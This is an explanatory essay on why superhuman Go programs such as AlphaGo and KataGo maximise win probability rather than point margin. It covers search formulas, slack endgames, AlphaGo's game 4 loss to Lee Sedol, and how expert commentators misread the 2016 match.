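# Win-probability maximisation and why the play of superhuman game programs puzzles human experts

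## How a Go program chooses a move, and what it is rewarded for

Win-probability maximisation means building a game program to make its estimated chance of winning from the current position as large as possible, regardless of the size of the win. In Go, an East Asian board game in which both sides finish with a score in points, human players instead judge a position largely by counting those points.

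The difference became a public puzzle in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals in the world. AlphaGo won 4–1, about ten years earlier than specialists in computer games had expected, and in 2017 it beat the champion Ke Jie in China. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2026) recalls that a few of AlphaGo's moves greatly surprised commentators, some of whom found them beautiful and creative. Other moves looked like plain mistakes. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how Go is scored, how a program chooses a move, and what its designers count as success.

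### The game and its score

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 crossings, called points, of a 19-by-19 grid. Black goes first. Stones never move once placed, but the opponent can capture them. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group is captured and removed from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points can never be captured, since the opponent cannot fill both at once.

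The object of Go is to hold more of the board than the other player, and capture is mostly a means to that end. The British Go Association tells newcomers that the board is large enough for a player to do somewhat badly in one area and still win by doing better elsewhere. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

When the game ends, the rules that Go programs normally use give each player one point for every point on the board they occupy or surround. Wu (2020) explains this scoring in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced the open-source program KataGo. Japanese rules count differently but nearly always give the same winner. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points called komi, typically 7.5. Komi is set by convention and has risen over time. NRICH, a mathematics education site, traces it from 4.5 points to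 5.5 and then, in Japan in 2002, to 6.5. Black had always won more often at the lower values.

The half point in komi rules out a draw. Suppose all 361 points end up with an owner. If Black holds 184 and White 177, Black leads by seven on the board but loses by half a point after komi. If Black holds 185 and White 176, Black wins by 1.5. A single point on the board can therefore decide the game, and the smallest possible margin is half a point, according to the Go site GoBase. By contrast, The Asia Business Daily's *[Stones and Stories] Is Counting Rare in Professional Go?* describes differences of several tens of points as common among amateurs, with some above 100.

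A player who wins by half a point advances to the next round just as a player who wins by fifty does. Professional games often end before the points are counted, because the player who is clearly behind resigns. In AlphaGo's formal match against the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, Fan Hui resigned four of the five games and lost the other by 2.5 points.

### From a position to a move

No program can search every line of play in Go to the end of the game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, estimates about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game, which makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences. A program therefore has to ignore most moves and judge positions without playing every line to its finish.

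In the decade before AlphaGo, Go programs judged positions by random play. *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, an IEEE Spectrum article by the builders of one such program, Fuego, describes the method. From a given position, the program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, records only a 1 for a win or a 0 for a loss, and starts again. If random play leads to a win 73 per cent of the time after move A and 54 per cent after move B, A is the better move. A simulated win by forty points counts the same as a win by half a point, so Go programs were already ignoring the margin of victory before AlphaGo.

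AlphaGo kept this kind of search and added two neural networks. One supplies the policy, which gives each legal move a probability based on how promising it looks before any reading ahead. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), which studies chess variants using a later program of the same family, describes these probabilities as a "first glance" at the board. DeepMind trained AlphaGo's policy on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. It then predicted the human's move in 57 per cent of positions it had not seen.

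The other network supplies the value estimate, a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the result from the current position. DeepMind trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a separate game the program had played against itself and labelled only with the winner.

Tree search combines the two. The program runs many playouts, each starting from the current position. In each playout, it follows lines it has already examined, choosing moves for both players, until it reaches a new position. It adds that position to the tree, estimates its value, and uses the estimate to update a running average for every move on the path. Each move's average therefore covers all the estimates found beneath it in the tree. AlphaGo gave equal weight to the value estimate and the result of one quick simulated game, whereas KataGo uses only the network's estimate.

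What remains is how the program decides, at each fork, which way to go. Wu prints KataGo's rule, known as PUCT. At each position the search takes the move *c* that has the largest value of

$$\mathrm{PUCT}(c) = V(c) + c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

*V(c)* is the running average just described, which measures how well the move has turned out in the playouts so far. *P(c)* is the probability that the policy gives the move. *N(c)* is the number of playouts that have gone through it, and the sum under the root adds up the playouts for all the candidate moves. The constant *c*<sub>PUCT</sub>, which is 1.1 in KataGo, sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The second term is large when the policy gives a move a high probability and the search has barely tried it, and it shrinks as more playouts go through the move.

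Suppose a program has run 100 playouts on two candidate moves. Move A has had 90 of them, averages 0.20, and has a policy probability of 0.7. Move B has had 10, averages 0.10, and has a policy probability of 0.3. A's total is 0.20 plus a bonus of about 0.08. B's is 0.10 plus a bonus of 0.30, so B gets the next playout even though its average is lower. If B's average stays the same, eight more playouts reduce its bonus enough for A to have the higher total again. If B's average rises, B continues to get playouts and may overtake A for good.

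Under this rule, a move to which the policy gives almost no probability gets almost no bonus, so the search may not examine it even if it is excellent. To counter this, Wu borrowed a technique from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. During training, he mixed random noise into the policy at the position where each search began, so that the search would sometimes try unexpected moves.

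When time runs out, the program normally plays the move with the most playouts, even if another move has a higher average result. Silver and colleagues chose this rule for AlphaGo because the count is less sensitive to outliers. The Fuego team's article gives the example of a move with 7 wins in 10 trials, which has a higher win rate than one with 65,000 wins in 100,000 but is a riskier choice. AlphaGo's match version, however, kept searching when the most-visited and highest-valued moves were different, and in test matches KataGo used a "lower-confidence-bound" rule, which lowers a move's score when there is little evidence for it.

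The program outputs a move, an estimate of how the game stands, and a tree of variations far too big for anyone to read through, but not the kind of reason a professional could give for the move.

### Two objectives

The designers choose the quantity that the search averages. AlphaGo's training gave a reward of zero for every move until the game ended, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The objective is therefore sign(*x*), where *x* is the final margin from the program's side, including komi, and is positive for a win and negative for a loss. If the program wins with probability *p*, the expected value of sign(*x*) is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, so maximising the expected result is the same as maximising the win probability. For example, AlphaGo resigned when its best move averaged below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10 per cent chance of winning. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) write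 in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaGo Zero, the successor that learned without human games, "estimates and optimises the probability of winning".

A program could instead maximise the expected margin, *x*. (KataGo's objective is a compromise, the sign of *x* plus a limited bonus for the score.) This would sometimes lead it to choose a very different move. Suppose a quiet move wins by 1.5 points in 95 cases out of 100 and loses by half a point in the other five, while an aggressive move wins by 30.5 points in 70 cases and loses by 20.5 in the other 30. A program that maximised the expected margin would play the aggressive move, even though the quiet one is more likely to win.

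| | Win probability | Expected sign(*x*) | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 95% | 0.90 | 1.4 points |
| Aggressive move | 70% | 0.40 | 15.2 points |

The program that maximises its margin plays the aggressive move and loses six times as often. This is the main reason designers of strong Go programs have mostly kept points out of the reward. When a search averages over outcomes, a modest chance of an enormous win can outweigh a near-certain small one.

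The conflict in the table comes entirely from uncertainty. A perfect player who could read every line to the end and always took the move with the largest guaranteed margin would never miss a win, because if any move guarantees a positive margin, the largest guaranteed margin is also positive. But even a perfect maximiser of sign(*x*) need not maximise the margin. Every winning move has the same sign, so it has no reason to prefer a win by forty points to a win by half a point, which is why programs habitually give points away.

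Go players argued over this two days after the Lee match ended. In the forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* (2016), Bill Spight said that, in general, a player maximises the chance of winning by maximising the difference in territory. Another member, zorq, called that clearly false, since an opponent may punish greed. Spight answered that a player who is punished for greed has not maximised the difference. Spight seems to have meant the margin a player ends up with, while zorq meant the margin a player can expect beforehand.

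A third member, Mike Novack, made a point that is probably more useful. Even if it is correct to maximise the probability of winning, he wrote, "we humans have no way to calculate that", and most of the time the two aims lead to the same move anyway. A professional cannot run thousands of playouts and average them, but can add up the territory that looks secure on each side, make an allowance for what is unsettled, and include komi. The resulting margin is a decent substitute for the win probability, because a ten-point lead protects against ten points' worth of later mistakes. It is also a rough one, since the same lead makes a win much more likely near the end of a game than at move 60 with weak groups all over the board. Strong players correct for that by feel, but after years of training on this measure, they see a move that gives up two points for nothing as bad.

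### Three explanations of a puzzling move

A superhuman program's move may look wrong to an expert because the program has a different objective. In that case, the expert is right that the move loses points, but the program is maximising its probability of winning. This explanation fits when the move loses points without a matching fall in the win probability.

The move's consequences may also lie beyond what the expert can read. In that case, the program and the expert need not have different aims. The move might be best even for a player who cares only about territory, with a benefit that appears dozens of moves later or on the far side of the board. Evidence for this tends to come late, from the rest of the game or from deeper analysis by other programs.

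A puzzling move may also be a mistake. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf, who writes Go software, gives two possible examples from the fourth game against Lee, which AlphaGo lost. Kierulf describes AlphaGo's moves 87 and 161 as threats that the opponent can easily refute and that lose points or at least reduce later opportunities. A refutation that a human can play out on the board is about the best evidence of error there is. The program's own win probability is much weaker evidence, because it rests on the same value estimates that may be wrong.

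These three explanations can overlap. Kierulf also connects the bad moves with AlphaGo's objective, because the quality of its play collapsed only when its chance of winning dropped. But each explanation calls for a different response from the expert. If the program's objective differs from the expert's, the expert's count is still sound and only the verdict needs changing. If the move is too deep for the expert, the expert's opinion of it is worth little. If the program has erred, the expert was right to object, and anyone relying on the program should have listened. All three cases look alike when the move is played. The best-known cases from 2016 to 2026 can be sorted by which explanation fits, and in several of them the experts at first chose the wrong one.

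## AlphaGo's loose moves when ahead and wild moves when behind

AlphaGo's objective is the sign of the final margin *x*, which is +1 for any win and −1 for any loss, regardless of size. Its loose play when ahead and wild play when behind both follow from this, although some of AlphaGo's worst moves have another cause.

### What a point is worth

A rough model shows how little a point can matter to the win probability. Suppose that, seen from some position, the final margin follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Its mean *m* is the lead the player can expect, and its standard deviation *s* measures how much is still unsettled. Wu uses the same approximation in one of KataGo's calculations. The win probability is then

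$$p=\Phi\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. The table uses two made-up values of *s*: 12 points for a middle game with several weak groups, and 3 points for a quiet endgame.

| Expected lead | Middle game: win probability | One more point adds | Endgame: win probability | One more point adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.3 percentage points | 50% | 13.1 percentage points |
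| 10 | 79.8% | 2.3 | 99.96% | 0.03 |
| 30 | 99.4% | 0.1 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

In an even endgame, one extra point greatly raises a player's win probability, but with a ten-point lead it adds only three hundredths of a percentage point. The model is symmetrical, so falling from ten points behind to eleven lowers the win probability by the same small amount.

A larger spread *s* brings *m*/*s* closer to zero and *p* closer to one half, which hurts the leader and helps the player who is behind. A player who leads by 10 with a spread of 5 wins 97.7 per cent of the time. A quiet move that cuts the lead to 6 but the spread to 2.5 raises this to 99.2 per cent. From the same starting position, the opponent wins 2.3 per cent of the time. A reckless attack that loses another five points on average but widens the spread to 15 raises this to 15.9 per cent. A player maximising the average margin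 would reject both moves.

### Two ways of giving points away

When AlphaGo is ahead, it would trade points for safety. Suppose one move wins by 12.5 points with probability 0.96 and another wins by 1.5 points with probability 0.98. AlphaGo would choose the second, giving up eleven points to halve its risk of losing from 4% to 2%. In practice, this might mean defending a group that is probably already alive, or letting the opponent have a corner instead of fighting over it. A program that maximises its probability of winning should accept any reduction in its winning margin that makes a win more likely.

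A program can also give points away and get nothing for them. When it is winning late in a game, nearly every sensible move may win. The running averages *V(c)* in the PUCT rule are then almost equal for all those moves, so they no longer affect which one the search tries next. The search instead picks the move with the largest *P(c)*/(1 + *N(c)*), the policy probability divided by one plus the number of playouts the move has received. Each playout lowers that move's ratio, so the ratios stay roughly equal and the playouts are divided roughly in proportion to the policy. Wu notes in a footnote that this happens when *V* is constant.

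Suppose move A keeps a lead of 4.5 points and has a policy probability of 0.3, while move B cuts the lead to 2.5 points and has a policy probability of 0.6. Both moves are certain to win, so the search divides its playouts roughly according to policy probability. After 1,000 playouts, A has about 300 and B about 600. The program plays the move with the most playouts, so it chooses B and gives up two points of its lead.

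Real averages are never exactly equal. In the model above, a larger lead is worth slightly more than a smaller one as long as anything is unsettled, so a player with perfect estimates would still take the extra points. But a difference of 0.03 percentage points is probably much smaller than the error in a network's estimate, so which move gets the higher estimate is largely a matter of chance.

Training does little to correct this. In AlphaZero, as Wu explains, the policy learns to predict how the search divided its playouts among moves. When the moves have equal values, that division roughly matches the old policy, and nothing in training favours the move worth more points. AlphaZero also resigned hopeless training games, which would have kept many decided endgames out of its training data.

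Once the program's lead is down to the minimum, wasting another point would change the winner, so the moves no longer have equal values and the search should favour the bigger one again. Near the end of a game, few enough moves remain for the search to work this out by reading ahead. A program that gives points away for nothing should therefore often win by the smallest possible margin, but seldom lose a game by doing so.

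### Slack endgames in practice

Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional who commentated on the Lee match in English, later made a YouTube series about games that AlphaGo played against itself. He often saw the winning side play carelessly in the endgame. It might lead by 1.5 or 2.5 points with twenty moves to go, then play enough slack moves, which give up points without changing who wins, to finish ahead by half a point. Redmond attributed this to AlphaGo's objective, which was to maximise its probability of winning, not its margin. The slack moves did not make the position any safer, which suggests that AlphaGo was choosing among moves it rated equally likely to win rather than trading points for safety.

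The most public example came on 23 May 2017 in Wuzhen, China, in the first game of AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Ke had Black, so AlphaGo started with 7.5 points of komi. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo prevails over Ke Jie 9P in first round of 3-game match* (2017) reports that they played to the last dame, the points worth nothing to either side. AlphaGo won by half a point, although SiliconANGLE's *Google’s AlphaGo AI narrowly beats the world’s top human Go player* (2017) reports that it had held a significant lead for most of the game.

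At the press conference after the game, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, explained the score by saying that AlphaGo "always tries to maximize its probability of winning", not the size of the winning margin (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017). He added that at each decision it takes the path to victory it estimates to be most certain, "with less risk". This is DeepMind's clearest public statement linking the objective to a particular result.

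Hassabis's explanation accounts for moves that trade points for safety, but not for moves that give up points for nothing, and the final score cannot show which kind used up AlphaGo's lead. To find out, one would need the program's win probability before and after each doubtful move, along with its estimates for the moves worth more points. The words "barely" and "narrowly" in the two headlines describe the score accurately, but the score is almost no guide to how close Ke came to winning, because a program that maximises win probability can turn a comfortable lead into half a point.

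The match against Lee Sedol a year earlier produced no final scores, because all five games ended in resignation, so the evidence from it consists of individual moves. Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who wrote notes after each game, describes an AlphaGo move in the endgame of game 2 that gave up free points and that many commentators called a mistake. He saw two possible explanations. Either the search had failed to detect that the move lowered AlphaGo's win percentage, or it had found that giving up the points raised that percentage, for example by forcing a series of replies that left less uncertain. Because AlphaGo went on to win, he was sure it was the second, which he called "consolidation".

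That conclusion is premature, because the points may have made no difference to AlphaGo's estimate. Irpan nearly made this point himself when he objected to another writer's explanation, in which AlphaGo compares a one-point win at 90 per cent with a ten-point win at 80 per cent. He pointed out that AlphaGo compares only the probabilities. If both had been 90 per cent, the larger margin would not have affected its choice.

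*Game 5*, Fan Hui's commentary published by DeepMind, gives a better record of AlphaGo trading territory for safety. Fan, the European champion, had access to AlphaGo's win rates. AlphaGo, playing White, estimated its chance of winning at 84 per cent after move 90. When Lee moved into the centre with move 91, AlphaGo did not try to protect its territory there. After some exchanges elsewhere, it played a solid one-space jump at move 100, which Fan took as a sign that it was well ahead. Its estimate was 86 per cent by move 106 and 92 per cent by move 144. A player counting territory might have defended the centre, but by AlphaGo's estimates, leaving it open did not reduce its chance of winning.

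Much later in the same game, around move 264 of 280, AlphaGo made what looks like a small slip, which Bill Spight describes in *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*. Each of two available plays would have prevented Lee from making a move that AlphaGo had to answer. By the usual method of counting, one was worth 1 point and the other 1.25, and AlphaGo chose the smaller. Spight called this a misstep rather than a mistake because it did not lose the game and may not even have lost AlphaGo a point. But he suspected that the larger play would be at least as good whatever the rest of the board looked like. The same choice could have decided another game, though he expected any strong program to work that out so close to the end.

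### Whether the lost points matter

The forum members who argued with Spight had a good reply, which was that professionals do the same. In *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, a player from Tokyo called ez4u wrote that professionals who judge themselves ahead may also reduce uncertainty instead of maximising the point difference, and that this is not unusual. Wu similarly says that strong players of strategy games in general choose simple options when winning and look for complications when losing. Lee's preparation took this into account, and according to Irpan, he tried to complicate game 3 because AlphaGo tended to simplify the board once it had a lead.

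Spight accepted that a leader can often play safe, and offered a method for doing so that the mathematician Elwyn Berlekamp had devised more than twenty years earlier. Go theorists use "temperature" to mean, roughly, how much the most valuable move on the board is worth. Under Berlekamp's strategy, a player answers every opposing move that raises the temperature and otherwise plays freely. Apart from mistakes and a kind of repeating fight called ko, the opponent can then gain no more than the current temperature. A player whose lead is bigger than that can safely be passive, and can check this by counting.

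Spight complained that many of the programs' moves looked silly rather than safe, particularly in the endgame. He wrote that a player who chooses a smaller move in a winning position may later make an error larger than the remaining margin. Another member, mitsun, replied that the program's estimate of risk surely includes this. Spight answered that the estimate itself has an error.

His answer is central to the dispute, as an example shows. Suppose a program estimates its lead at 6.5 points, but it has misjudged one group and will lose four points there, so its true lead is 2.5. If it plays the rest of the game accurately, it wins by 2.5. If it first gives up four other points because its estimate shows that it can win without them, it loses by 1.5.

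A member called lightvector, the name under which Wu publishes KataGo, wrote in *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* that Zen and other Go programs had lost games this way when they were at strong amateur level. A blind spot made the program too optimistic about one part of the board, and it gave up points elsewhere until the misjudged area decided the game. Another member, Uberdude, described a game Zen played against the Korean professional Park Junghwan when it was already at top professional level. Kim Jiseok, another professional, judged that Zen had been ahead by about the value of komi. Zen gave up part of that lead, then misjudged some dead stones as alive, had trouble with the komi and rules in use, and lost.

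Wu nevertheless thought the programmers were right to leave the objective alone. He argued that slack moves lose a game only if the program is wrong about not needing the points. Correcting such misjudgements would make the slack moves harmless and strengthen the program in every other phase of the game too. The programmers had also found that maximising wins in the playouts worked far better than any version of expected point difference they had tried.

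Wu agreed with Spight, however, that a program's "probability of winning" is not an objective chance. He suggested that the closest human equivalent to the value network's estimate might be the chance of winning if both sides played on like drunk, middling amateurs in a very fast game, with good shape and counting but poor tactics. Spight believed, from impression alone, that such estimates get worse late in the game and understate the leader's chances, so that one could make money by betting on the leader at the program's odds. He proposed testing this on professional games by comparing a program's estimates after a fixed number of moves with the eventual results.

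Robert Jasiek, another member, argued that AlphaGo's search has holes, citing move 79 of game 4. He wrote that it should therefore play the best endgame it can, so that it is in a better position on the rare occasions when a hole affects its play. Wu's answer is a sound guide to how programmers should spend their time, but it does not refute Jasiek's point, because nobody knows in advance which misjudgements remain.

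### Game 4: the wedge at move 78

AlphaGo led the match 3–0 when the fourth game began on 13 March 2016. It played Black and held a strong position through the first half of the game (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*). Then Lee played move 78, a wedge (a stone placed between two of the opponent's) in the centre of the board. AlphaGo answered it wrongly and resigned after 180 moves.

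Experts disagreed about whether the wedge should have worked. The Chinese professional Gu Li called it divine. But two professionals commentating for the American Go Association could not make it succeed if Black answered correctly (Uberdude, 2016, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*). After going through the game carefully, Redmond was also convinced that the move did not work but somehow provoked a fatal mistake (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). If he is right, AlphaGo still had a good position after move 78 and lost it with move 79.

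AlphaGo was losing for some time before its estimated chance of winning fell. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer* (2016) includes Hassabis's messages from the day of the game. The value network put AlphaGo's chances at about 70 per cent at move 79, and the figure dropped sharply only at move 87. Hassabis first wrote that AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well and, as Irpan recalls, then had to explain that he meant the estimated win percentage. AlphaGo also took longer over move 87 than over the moves before it, according to a time chart discussed by a member in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*. A sudden change in the evaluation would explain the extra time, since the match version kept searching when its most-visited move was no longer its highest-valued one.

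AlphaGo was unprepared partly because its policy gave the wedge almost no weight. According to Uberdude, Hassabis said in an interview that AlphaGo had put the chance of the move at less than 1 in 10,000. Under the PUCT rule, such a low probability delays when the search first tries a move. Suppose the policy strongly favours one reply, which has received nearly all of the *N* playouts. Its bonus is then proportional to about 1/√*N*, while an untried reply with probability *q* has a bonus proportional to *q*√*N*. The two are equal when *N* is about 1/*q*. If the replies' averages are the same, the search does not try a 1-in-10,000 reply until about 10,000 playouts have reached the position where the opponent could play it. If the favoured reply looks better for the opponent, it takes longer still.

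That explains why AlphaGo missed the wedge when it chose move 77. It explains move 79 less well, because by then every playout started with the wedge on the board. Uberdude suggests that missing the wedge contributed to move 79, because the search can reuse the part of its tree that follows the move actually played, and for the wedge there would have been little to reuse. AlphaGo had to start almost from nothing in a complicated fight, although it still had time to search.

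Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer who had worked on AlphaGo and operated it during the match, discussed the failure at Leiden University on 29 June 2016. According to *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a summary of the talk in wineandgolover, his slide listed two causes, each with a question mark. The correct answer may have been too deep in the tree, or the value network may have been weak there because its training set held too few similar positions. Both causes would explain the failure as a plain error. A version of AlphaGo that maximised its margin, with the same networks and search, would have had just as much trouble finding the right answer at move 79, even though that answer would have been just as useful to it.

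### Why a losing program makes threats that fail

Once the estimate had dropped, AlphaGo's play became much worse. Irpan, who had played about ten games of Go in his life, could see that one of the moves was awful. Lee was by then short of time, with sixty seconds for each move from move 90, but he still replied well. AlphaGo made both of the failed threats that Kierulf criticises, moves 87 and 161, during this phase.

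Maximising win probability explains why AlphaGo did not try to keep its losses small, but not why it would choose a threat that fails. A desperate attack makes sense for a losing player if it raises the chance of winning, as in the example where the chance went from 2.3 to 15.9 per cent. A threat with an obvious answer does not make sense, because after Lee answers, AlphaGo is in the same lost position with fewer points or fewer resources for later.

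Kierulf's explanation is that tree search averages over the opponent's replies. When AlphaGo considered such a threat, it could find the reply that refuted it. But some of its playouts went to replies that ignored the threat, and AlphaGo did very well in those. These replies raised the threat's average result even though no professional would play them. The table below uses invented figures and assumes that 8 per cent of playouts go to replies that ignore the threat.

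| | Quiet move | Threat, if answered | Threat, if ignored | Average for the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program is behind | 5% | 3% | 90% | 10.0% |
| Program is ahead | 95% | 93% | 99% | 93.5% |

In both rows, if the opponent answers the threat correctly, the program ends up two percentage points worse off than if it had played the quiet move. When the program is ahead, the threat's average win probability is lower than the quiet move's, so the program avoids the threat. When it is behind, the threat's average is twice the quiet move's, so the program plays it. The results differ because win probability cannot exceed 100 per cent. An opponent's blunder can add only a few points when the program is at 95 per cent, but it can add 85 points when the program is at 5 per cent. The same flaw in the search can therefore stay hidden while a program is winning and ruin its play as soon as it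 falls behind, which fits the sudden change in game 4.

More playouts reduce the error, because the search gradually moves away from replies that turn out badly for the opponent. Kierulf argued for a more direct remedy, in which the program assumes the best reply instead of averaging over all of them, because whether an opponent will answer a threat is a yes-or-no decision. In the example, the program would then compare 3 per cent with 5 and play the quiet move. He also thought that AlphaGo's value network would have rated the exchange as a loss, but that the simulated games, which counted equally in the evaluation, favoured it. Kierulf was an outside developer working from the published design, and DeepMind did not confirm his account.

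Another flaw, which programmers call the horizon effect, would also favour such moves. Suppose the search finds that a fight is lost because it reads as far as the decisive capture, 20 moves ahead. If the program first makes a threat elsewhere and the opponent answers, the capture is 22 moves ahead. Lines that begin with the threat may stop before they reach it, and the value network, which had already misjudged the fight, assesses the position instead. Those lines look better only because they leave out the capture. Once the two moves have been played, the capture is again 20 moves away, and another threat puts it out of the search's reach again. Huang listed the horizon effect on his slide as a possible cause of move 79. It would explain the later threats at least as well, though no search tree from those moves has been published to confirm it.

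Irpan described the result as a downward spiral that had already ruined games for weaker programs. The program makes a crazy move that would work only if the opponent erred, the opponent replies sensibly, and the position gets worse, which leaves the program even more dependent on an error. He had seen a small version of this in his own research when he tested a tree search on tic-tac-toe. If the opponent had two ways to complete a line, the program blocked neither. It made two in a row of its own and depended on getting another turn. Blocking one line would not have saved the game, since the opponent would complete the other. Every move lost against correct play, so the moves were tied at the lowest value, just as moves in a winning position can be tied at the highest, and only the playouts containing a blunder distinguished them.

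Irpan thought that AlphaGo might have been right to gamble, given that it evaluated moves by playing against itself and had no information that its opponent was Lee Sedol. He wrote that a human in its place would have limited the damage and waited for a chance elsewhere. But limiting the damage is also good policy for a program that maximises only its chance of winning. A three-point deficit is easier to recover than a fifteen-point one against any opponent, and unused threats may decide a later fight. If AlphaGo's estimates had been accurate, the same objective would have led it to keep those points and threats.

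DeepMind's later work supports this distinction between the objective and the errors. Huang told the Leiden audience that the latest version of AlphaGo answered move 78 correctly. According to the thread's summary of the talk, the fix seems to have been mostly more training. The objective stayed the same, as the half-point win over Ke Jie showed a year later. An audience member asked Huang how many more such weaknesses AlphaGo's network had, but the summary includes no answer.

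## How expert commentators misjudged the games against Lee Sedol

In games 1, 2 and 5, the professionals watching often could not tell who was leading, and at times they thought it was Lee. The best-known example is Michael Redmond, who reportedly expected Lee to win game 1 until shortly before Lee resigned. AlphaGo also misjudged game 4, where its estimated win probability was far too high for a few moves.

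Commentators mostly talked about the score, so a commentator who calls a game close and a program that gives White a 92 per cent chance of winning can both be right. They contradict each other only if the commentator says Black is ahead.

### Game 1

Lee played Black and resigned after move 186. In DeepMind's report on the game, Hassabis described the players as neck and neck throughout. The Los Angeles Times article *Google’s AlphaGo software beats human Go champion in first match* (2016) likewise reports that commentators thought the game was close, that both sides made mistakes, and that nobody could predict the result until near the end.

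The people with access to AlphaGo's evaluation judged the game differently. *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* (Chouard, 2016) describes the scene in the VIP room, where Chouard, an editor at *Nature*, was watching with Hassabis and David Silver, one of AlphaGo's lead researchers. About three hours into the game, Hassabis passed his phone to other Google executives, whose smiles showed that they were fairly sure of winning. Silver had already whispered that it was looking good. Towards the end, Redmond told the public that the game was still "very close", while Hassabis frowned and shook his head. Lee resigned three and a half hours into the game.

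By this account, DeepMind's team knew the likely result about half an hour before the commentators did, though AlphaGo's figures may have favoured it for longer. Redmond does not predict a winner in this account. The claim that he did rests on the memory of one viewer, who recalled two games into the match that Redmond had thought Lee was winning, had said near the end that he did not expect it to be close, and was visibly surprised by the resignation. The viewer was fairly confident Redmond meant that Lee would win comfortably. If so, Redmond had the wrong winner and must have changed his mind about the margin at some point. If he meant only what Chouard heard, he may have been right, because the game ended without anyone counting the points.

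Redmond probably understood AlphaGo's moves individually, even though he misjudged, or at least could not settle, their combined effect. Two days later, he reviewed the game for American Go E-Journal. He thought that Lee had overreached with move 27 but had mostly recovered, and that AlphaGo's move 102 then surprised Lee. Redmond himself had expected that move. He found nothing original in AlphaGo's play, which he called "just plainly strong".

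Lee was gloomier than the commentators. At the press conference he said he felt he had made a mistake early on and had carried the burden of it through the whole game. But Silver, who had seen the program's statistics, said Lee had "pushed AlphaGo to its limits", so "close" may have been the correct verdict for much of the afternoon.

### Games 2 and 3

Game 2 provides better evidence of a misjudgement. AlphaGo, playing Black, won when Lee resigned after 211 moves. According to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016), Hassabis said that AlphaGo's estimate had firmly favoured a win from about the midway point, when the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. Redmond said afterwards that he had given Lee a pretty good chance until the middle game, that the game was then close for a while, and that "almost before you notice it"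 AlphaGo had built up an advantage.

Some experts went further and thought Lee was ahead. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post written between games 2 and 3, cites an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches after move 37, the move that had startled Redmond. AlphaGo's own evaluation reportedly showed a steady advantage in the last quarter of the game. The post also raises the question of who could check the experts' judgments, since AlphaGo itself was the only stronger judge available in March 2016.

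DeepMind's team did not fully trust the program either. In remarks reported in the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016), Hassabis admitted that the team was not very confident towards the end of game 2, because the professionals kept changing their minds about who was winning. Meanwhile, AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning kept rising. The team could see this estimate, but expert opinion made them doubt it. Their doubt turned out to be misplaced in game 2, which AlphaGo won, but it would have been justified in game 4, which AlphaGo lost.

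Lee said he never felt he was leading in game 2, although two days later he also said he had missed chances in it. The Korean commentator Yoo Changhyuk blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made in overtime, when he had one minute per move. By AlphaGo's estimate, Lee was already losing when he entered overtime. Yoo may still have been partly right, because good play can save an unfavourable position. But if the estimate was accurate, Lee had fallen behind long before he made those mistakes.

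Even the final margin is uncertain. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016), written on the day of the game, puts AlphaGo ahead by "a few points", while the association's later match report has Lee more than 10 points behind. If experts can differ this much about a nearly finished board, they can easily disagree about who is leading at move 100.

AlphaGo's lead in game 3 seems to have been visible to everyone, and reports of the game describe no comparable confusion. AlphaGo made a large territory, Lee's attack petered out and he struggled from then on. He started a big, complicated ko fight late in the game but resigned after move 176.

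### Game 5, move by move

In September 2016, DeepMind published commentaries on all five games by Fan Hui and two top professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. They include assessments AlphaGo made during play (Garlock, 2016, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*). The commentary on game 5, in which AlphaGo played White, is *Renewal* (Fan, Gu and Zhou, 2016), already cited for AlphaGo's solid jump at move 100. It gives enough figures to follow AlphaGo's estimate through most of the game.

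| Move | AlphaGo's win probability | What had happened on the board |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 56% | White protected a corner; Black seemed to have a lot of territory |
| 58–59 | Barely changed | One of White's groups died |
| 68 | Above 70% | White made a large profit along the bottom |
| 80 | 76% | Lee had just played safe with 79, and White took the centre |
| 90 | 84% | Lee had tried to reduce White's area and made it bigger |
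| 106 | 86% | White protected a corner |
| 144 | 92% | Lee had just played a move that many commentators thought too passive |

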